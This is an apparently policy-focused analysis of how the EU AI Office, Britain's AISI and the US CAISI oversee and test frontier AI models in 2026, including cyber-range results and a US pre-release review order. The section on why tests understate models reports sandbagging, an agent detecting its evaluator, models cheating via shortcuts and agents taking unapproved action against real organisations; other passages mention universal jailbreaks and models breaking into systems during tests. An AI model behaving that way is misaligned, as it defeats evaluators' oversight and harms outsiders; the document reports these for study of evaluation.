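The Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to running their own tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this requirement as a response to long-standing concerns about companies evaluating their own models.

According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company does not need an outside evaluator if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception could become important, because few organisations can test a frontier model well.

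An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished product may not be able to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or has only been trained to refuse. The Code's examples of evaluator access go much further, and include the model's activations (the numbers inside it as it works), its gradients (how its output would change if its weights changed slightly), its logits (the scores it gives each possible next fragment of text) and its written chain of thought. Evaluators may also get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which is probably the most useful of these for measuring what a criminal could do with a stolen copy.

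But the Code's examples do not set a minimum for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. They found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less rigorous and less trustworthy. A company could give an evaluator ordinary customer access for a few days and argue that this was appropriate for the test. The AI Office could disagree, but only if it knew what access the evaluator had.

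### From a conversation to a recall

The Commission can increase pressure on a provider step by step, starting with informal talks it calls technical compliance dialogues. The AI Office began holding these with providers in 2025, and in an official FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes them as "a first tool of choice". According to the FAQ, "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the talks would continue and perhaps intensify. The formal powers are for cases where the talks do not settle the matter.

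Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its work.

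Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model to judge compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. A formal alert from the scientific panel is one likely trigger for a risk investigation.

The Commission set out the details of its testing powers in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Its access can include everything the provider's own employees can reach. It can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot make a test useless by slowing it down. It can also make the provider turn off logging of the testers' activity, because the provider might otherwise work out which dangers they were looking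 for and adjust the model. The Commission has spelled out for its own tests much of what the Code leaves vague for private evaluators.

The Commission can bring in outside experts to carry out evaluations. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with model providers in at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission. This is sensible, but the people with the most experience of testing frontier models probably got it by working for the companies that make them.

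Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if it has tested the model under Article 92, or had an expert do so, and the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For this measure, a company's documents are not enough, however alarming they are.

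The Commission can sometimes address a risk without first evaluating the model. If a provider offers to reduce the risk during formal talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not mention a prior evaluation, but the measure must be "necessary and appropriate", which would be hard to show without one.

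The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie (first-examination) finding that the company has broken the Act. This is the closest the AI Office comes to having the power to stop a release. A company subject to such an order could well argue in court that the power goes beyond what a procedural regulation can create, because Article 93 does not mention interim orders.

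Recall works best when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off for European customers. It has little effect on models with open weights.

#### The fines

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

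The same maximum applies if a company breaks its duties under the Act, refuses to provide information, gives a misleading answer, denies access for an evaluation or ignores a required measure. Christoph gives a lower maximum for violations involving information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 contains no such limit. With a lower maximum, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse an evaluation than to fail it.

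To fine a company, the Commission must show that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to act, and an information request or a request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

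Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for interviews with staff or inspections of company premises. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, those powers are in the rules for AI systems and cover only systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These include products such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying model, so the office may be able to question a developer's staff about the product even though it cannot question them about the model.

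### The first information requests

The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It probably sent the requests for information on Monday 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right because the requests were reported on 26 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that day that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said the requests went out that week, and Borak (2026), of the regulatory news service MLex, also reported them. The later date may come from Virkkunen's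 LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The Commission sent requests to two groups. It asked the first, some developers of the "most advanced" models, about safety and security. Virkkunen said that the Commission wanted to know how they prevent people, or AI itself, from stealing a model, including how they physically protect their infrastructure. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. The answers about access could help settle what "appropriate" means, since the Commission will be able to compare what different companies consider reasonable.

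The more than 30 companies in the other group had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said these developers had not published the training summary or had not responded to informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reported that many other companies had published only sketchy summaries. The two groups may overlap, because Mätzler describes the Article 55 questions as additional ones for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission has not named any recipient or said how many got the safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission did not write to every provider because it had been in close contact with some for months.

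The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little misleading. Under the rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, though it can be fined for a false answer. Article 91 has no such category for models, and a provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. Nothing in Article 101 requires a second request, so sending one seems to be the Commission's choice.

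The requests are a preliminary step and do not mean that the Commission has found a violation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and had not published any findings or announced any penalties.

### Is the AI Office big enough?

Before the powers took effect, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, Virkkunen said in reply to a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

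Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation in Brussels, that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all 38 recruits had joined the safety unit, it would have had about 80. The 2026 amendments also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and to those inside the largest online platforms and search engines, so some of the new staff may never work on frontier models.

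A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and the Commission can appoint any of them to evaluate a model without a separate selection procedure. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, is the office's lead scientific adviser and will support its testing. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, and it is not a standing laboratory.

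The Commission's plans for its own test environments are modest. It has called for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The AI Office needs tests, but it would not need a data centre to run a frontier model, because it can demand access to the provider's. Testing an agent means building a simulated company network or workplace for it to act in, and keeping that environment difficult enough as models improve. A contractor can do that, though the office would still need staff who can judge the quality of the tests.

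At this size, some of the powers are more useful than others. An information request takes a regulator little effort, because the company does most of the work. The copyright letters are the best evidence so far that legal force makes a difference. At least some of the recipients had ignored informal questions, and within about seven weeks of the letters the Commission had answers from more than 30 companies to review. It has not disclosed whether the answers were adequate or whether any company refused.

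Informal contact had also achieved something on safety. Most of the relevant providers had signed the Code before anyone could fine them, and Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. But that access was voluntary. Before August, Virkkunen herself told Parliament that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory. It is also hard to know how much of this cooperation was independent of the law, because every company knew when the powers would begin.

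Another advantage of published powers is that both sides know the rules. A provider knows what the Commission may ask for, how long it has to reply, where it can appeal, and that its competitors face the same demands. An official applying informal pressure can ask for more from a friendly company than from a stubborn one, which punishes cooperation.

The size of the office matters much more for evaluations. Under Article 93 the Commission cannot require a company to reduce a systemic risk until somebody has tested the model, and a small team could easily spend so long on one model that its successor is already on sale. The complaint about staffing is therefore strongest for systemic risks, where the danger is greatest. A small office can still fine a company for missing documents, false answers or refusing testers access to the model, and those fines could be enormous for a large developer.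 But it would struggle to show that a fully cooperative company was wrong about its own model.

Christoph looks to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, for a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. It issued no fines in those early cases during the first year, but platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously. But the team that handled these cases was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on years of experience with competition cases.

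## Government testing in Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model but has few people to test it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation set up in 2023 inside the science and technology department, has the staff but cannot demand access. It often tests models before their launch, with the developers' agreement. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, also relies on agreements and has about an eighth of AISI's budget.

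The British and American testing bodies both began as AI safety institutes and later dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AISI concentrates on AI abilities in areas that matter to national security, such as cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Its blog also lists work on companies' own monitoring, including attempts to defeat the internal systems that frontier developers use to watch their models.

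### From agreement to report

A government evaluation starts with an agreement between the institute and a developer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary. In July 2025 a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken over the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then found a way to exploit them that worked about half the time. OpenAI got expert help in finding and fixing weaknesses its own staff had missed, which suggests why it signed the agreements.

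AISI's test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, illustrates the remaining steps. The developer first has to provide the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, OpenAI supplied an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the cyber safeguards, and AISI tested it from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week.

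Removing the safeguards kept the model's refusals from hiding its abilities. AISI tests the safeguards separately, by trying to break them. The time its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some bypass.

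AISI tested the model on Zero Energy, a "cyber range", or simulated computer network in which testers can stage an attack without harming anyone. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate areas for office work, network management and research. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped to review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists some of the protections, including signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. In earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find a path that nobody had planted, according to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2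 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Testers then try to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, which they call elicitation. They give it suitable tools, a clear goal, and enough time and computing power. In Zero Energy, each model started with a computer connected to the simulated network, no login credentials, and the sole goal of gaining administrative control of the research area. It then worked without human help.

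Scoring depends on the test. In an older range called The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, AISI counts how many steps a model completes. In Zero Energy the main result is whether the model reached the goal. These are the results that AISI published in 2026 for three of its ranges:

| Range | Model | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
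| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At those medians, the 23 successful runs cost about $7,000 in total, which is little compared with the five months AISI spent building the range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs but might still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have the same record about one time in twenty. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is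 far too large to be luck.

The models' methods surprised AISI as much as the score did. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which the institute had seen in its earlier ranges.

The last step is reporting. AISI shared its findings with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. On 1 December it published a blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), along with the technical report, and the NCSC published advice for British organisations. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and that customers who want wider access must pass extra security checks.

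ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the Prime Minister drew on AISI's research when he warned a parliamentary committee of a "tipping point". AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months. Burnham has offered to share AISI's expertise with other countries, and wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risk.

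The results for GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two weeks after the model went on sale, so their publication could not have affected the launch. AISI did provide an outside check on OpenAI's own safety rating. It said the results supported the company's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability, the higher of the two levels in its framework. A government test could also have supplied independent evidence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, whose autonomy OpenAI judged from its own proxy tests. For the Astra models, though, OpenAI had already chosen its strictest rating, and AISI only had to agree. The arrangement would face a harder test if AISI found a model more dangerous than its developer had announced. AISI could warn ministers and the public, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model and whether to let AISI test the next one.

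### What the network test shows about real attacks

The Zero Energy results are very good evidence that the models have a dangerous ability, but it is harder to judge how much that ability would help an attacker in the real world.

The biggest complication is a mistake by AISI. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's explanation that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began in roughly the position of an intruder who has already got inside, so the test could not establish whether they would have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

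The network also had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Its machines did have automated protection, an improvement on AISI's earlier ranges, which AISI described as lacking active defenders and defensive tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, which is long enough for an alert team to notice something odd, though it is uncertain whether one would have. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not run well inside the simulation, and it used software patches from before September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on.

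The simulation was harder than real life in other ways, because it had no employees to make mistakes and no forgotten old machines. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI thinks better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human steering it could improve the results. It wants readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

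That description seems right for what the models can do once inside a network, but it is less convincing for a whole attack, because of the accidental head start. Haigh was more careful. He said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

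Customers get only the version with safeguards. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, which try to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky.

These defences work only while the model stays on OpenAI's servers. AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Anyone could then remove the safeguards, so AISI's test conditions give a fair idea of what criminals may have within a year or so. Haigh advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis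 from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Why a test can understate a model

A success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may not have got the model to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in Zero Energy could mean that it cannot break into such a network, or that it needed better tools or more time.

Evaluators usually cap how much computing power an agent can use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the whole field seems to advance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If cost rises in proportion to tokens, its fastest run used about 22 million. If AISI had set a cap of 10 million, as a testing team on a small budget might well do, it would probably have recorded no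 successes and concluded that the model was no better than its predecessor.

Short access has the same effect. GPT-6 Astra's median run would have filled almost half of a four-day testing window, leaving little time to repair a faulty test and start again. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get limited time. This is a bigger problem for models with runs this long than for a chatbot that answers questions in seconds.

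A test also measures only one version of a model, and developers keep changing their models. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it succeeded in six of ten attempts at The Last Ones, up from three. Some of that improvement could be luck, since two equally good models with ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, so the earlier result was probably out of date within weeks.

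Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. Although the institute had tried to hide signs of where the agent was, OpenClaw identified AISI by name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this could deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging cannot produce a success, so it casts no doubt on the Astra results, but it is a reason for caution when a model does badly on such a test.

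Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer through an unintended shortcut may get credit for a skill it lacks, or may reveal a different and equally worrying skill.

Evaluators have answers to some of these problems. AISI published a structured protocol for elicitation in 2025, and has since released software that stops a test once its estimate is stable, so that a fixed budget covers more testing. To catch cheating, its staff read the record of what an agent did, and another of its tools, Transect, helps them follow long runs and check their interpretations. For sandbagging, it has run an "auditing game" that compared ten ways of detecting models that hide their abilities. There is no equally direct remedy for a model that notices it is being tested. Evaluators can make the environment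 more realistic, but this makes it more dangerous if an agent gets out. AISI learned this in 2026, when agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic because a real attacker would have internet access.

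Good tests also become outdated quickly. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute used it. Two models have now solved it every time, so it can distinguish stronger models only by speed and cost. Harder tests exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the private evaluator's FrontierCyber suite, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An institute that takes five months to build each test, while new models arrive every few weeks, still needs to develop several at once. Its ability to do so depends far more on its budget for skilled staff than on the price of running a model.

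### CAISI and the end of public reports

That is a serious problem for CAISI, which gets $10 million a year. Its work began under President Biden, when leading companies agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the American and British institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute that year. The two institutes then jointly tested one model from each company before release. They published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US institute CAISI and redefined its role at the start of Trump's second term, but the testing continued. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations.

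CAISI went through three leaders in about four months in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left within a week of taking over in April. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the administration fired him, while Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House asked him to resign. Some officials linked his departure to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, Arvind Raman then became interim head. He also runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, so the centre has not had a full-time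 director since Fall left.

CAISI was gaining influence with developers during the same months. In May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, which gave it agreements with most of the leading American companies. Hindustan Times reports that White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order set up a classified testing framework. In June, after Trump signed it, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

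There are good reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help the next attacker, and a security agency may be able to use classified knowledge of real attacks in its tests. But AISI's December report shows that an institute can publish how often a model succeeded, what it cost and what was wrong with the test without explaining how to carry out the attack. Secrecy would also keep results from companies and researchers, who used CAISI's public findings.

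The loss may be smaller than it looks, because CAISI was never very open. NDTV points out that CAISI published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but revealed little about how it evaluates models. There has also been at least one exception to the halt, again for a Chinese model. In July AISI and CAISI's joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was published on a British government website. It found that the model trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

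OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI, both by talking with administration officials about preserving CAISI's power and by calling on policymakers to give it more money. CAISI is a civilian body that works by agreement, and developers who have worked with it for two years may well prefer it to security officials who could decide that a model is too risky to release. Inside the White House, CAISI faced opposition from Cairncross and his allies, who wanted security considerations to count for more, and from advisers such as David Sacks, who warned that too much testing by anyone could slow down American companies.

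In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. If the centre published its findings, outsiders could judge between these views by comparing those findings with AISI's for the same models, as they could when the two institutes published joint evaluations in 2024.

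## The 2026 US order on testing models before release

CAISI stopped publishing its reports because of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release and gives security agencies the leading role. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the order was a notable departure for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order and consistently resisted proposals that might slow the industry.

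The White House had pulled an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly because Trump worried that it would hold back American companies in their competition with Chinese ones. That draft reportedly asked developers for up to 90 days' access to a model, while the order he signed asks for no more than 30. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and a stronger model, Astra, by 9 September, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than GPT-5.6's time as the company's best model.

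### What the order provides for

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create new duties or penalties for companies unless Congress has already granted that power, so the 2026 order relies on developers' consent. Its provisions on frontier models are in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

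Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for working with developers. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks.

The director of the NSA uses the benchmarks, which measure a model's cyber abilities, to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role in designing the system, but the order does not list it among those the NSA director must consult about thresholds. Because the process considers only cyber ability, a model would not qualify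 on the grounds that it could help someone make a biological weapon or tends to evade its developer's control.

A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Under the order, this period ends when the selected partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release.

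The developer and the government choose the partners together, with the aim of helping defenders. Under another section, CISA must make it easier for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. They could then find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers had tools as good. The Treasury also leads a new clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

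Section 3 ends with an assurance to industry that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Within two weeks, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

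The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that malicious actors may target the sensitive model details that federal systems would hold.

### The GPT-5.6 rollout

Before the framework existed, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos. The request came out of talks with two White House offices, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which draws on reporting by The Information.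 After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Sam Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had. Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, mentions only that the company had told the government about its partners' participation. If the memo is accurate, officials could veto individual customers, while the order only provides for officials and developers to choose partners together. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people who defend networks.

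The preview lasted 13 days. Holmberg (2026) writes in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the July launch came weeks after the postponement.

No law required OpenAI to agree to any of this. But the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, and a company that has seen that happen may well treat a voluntary request as an order. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the labs probably decided resisting would hurt them more than complying.

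### A framework that few people have seen

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials briefed a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that attended have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

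Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Developers keep the model in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model together, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

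The framework also limits employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff, which would make this one of the few American rules to restrict internal use. If so, the restriction would come late, since staff may already have worked with a nearly finished model for months.

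The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and does not restrict them after release, which leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). That is a fair defence of excluding Chinese developers, because a voluntary scheme depends on companies that want the American government's goodwill. But the exclusion also applies to American developers. If the reports are right, an American company could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, which it could not then withdraw.

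By 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as an apparent shift towards what the president called corporate "self-policing". Officials and the signatories met on 3 December and agreed deadlines for the controls and audits (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). The accord does not explain how the June framework works, and the administration does not appear to have published its findings or a list of the models it has reviewed.

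### Five questions about the process

De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it.

A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and so subject to review, but cannot work out the answer from published criteria. One of Axios's sources said the definition amounts to the government telling companies they will know when they are making a frontier model. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She wants the government to publish the categories of ability that matter, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director reaches a decision, so that a company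 can predict before the end of a training run whether it faces a review. This matters most to smaller companies, which cannot easily contact the White House.

The clearest part of the order is its 30-day limit on the review, but neither the order nor the GPT-5.6 episode made clear when the period starts, whether officials can extend it, or what happens when it runs out. The order also sets no limit on how long a model can stay with the trusted partners after the 30 days, and GPT-5.6 spent its 13 days at that stage. De Mooy would let the developer release the model once the time is up unless the government names a legal power to restrict it and gives its reasons.

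De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with early access at the start of August, and the government had not published any criteria for choosing them. It was also unclear whether a foreign government could qualify (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). A few weeks' head start with the best cyber model is worth a lot to a bank or a software company, and its competitors cannot find out how to apply. University researchers and small firms are unlikely to have the contacts to negotiate for a place.

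The order gives developers no way to appeal a decision and states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer could in theory ignore the government and release its model, but agencies would still have their other powers. Cooperation may not protect a company either. Anthropic had reportedly worked with the government to find flaws in Fable, one of its two withdrawn models, and had heard no objection to its release. De Mooy asks for a written explanation, a defined way out of any restriction, and an appeal to a different authority, as companies have in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

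The public learns the least. The order requires no public reports, CAISI's assessments have mostly stopped, and the final framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly before a model's release. De Mooy would settle for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided, plus prompt notice of any restriction.

### The case for secrecy and the reply

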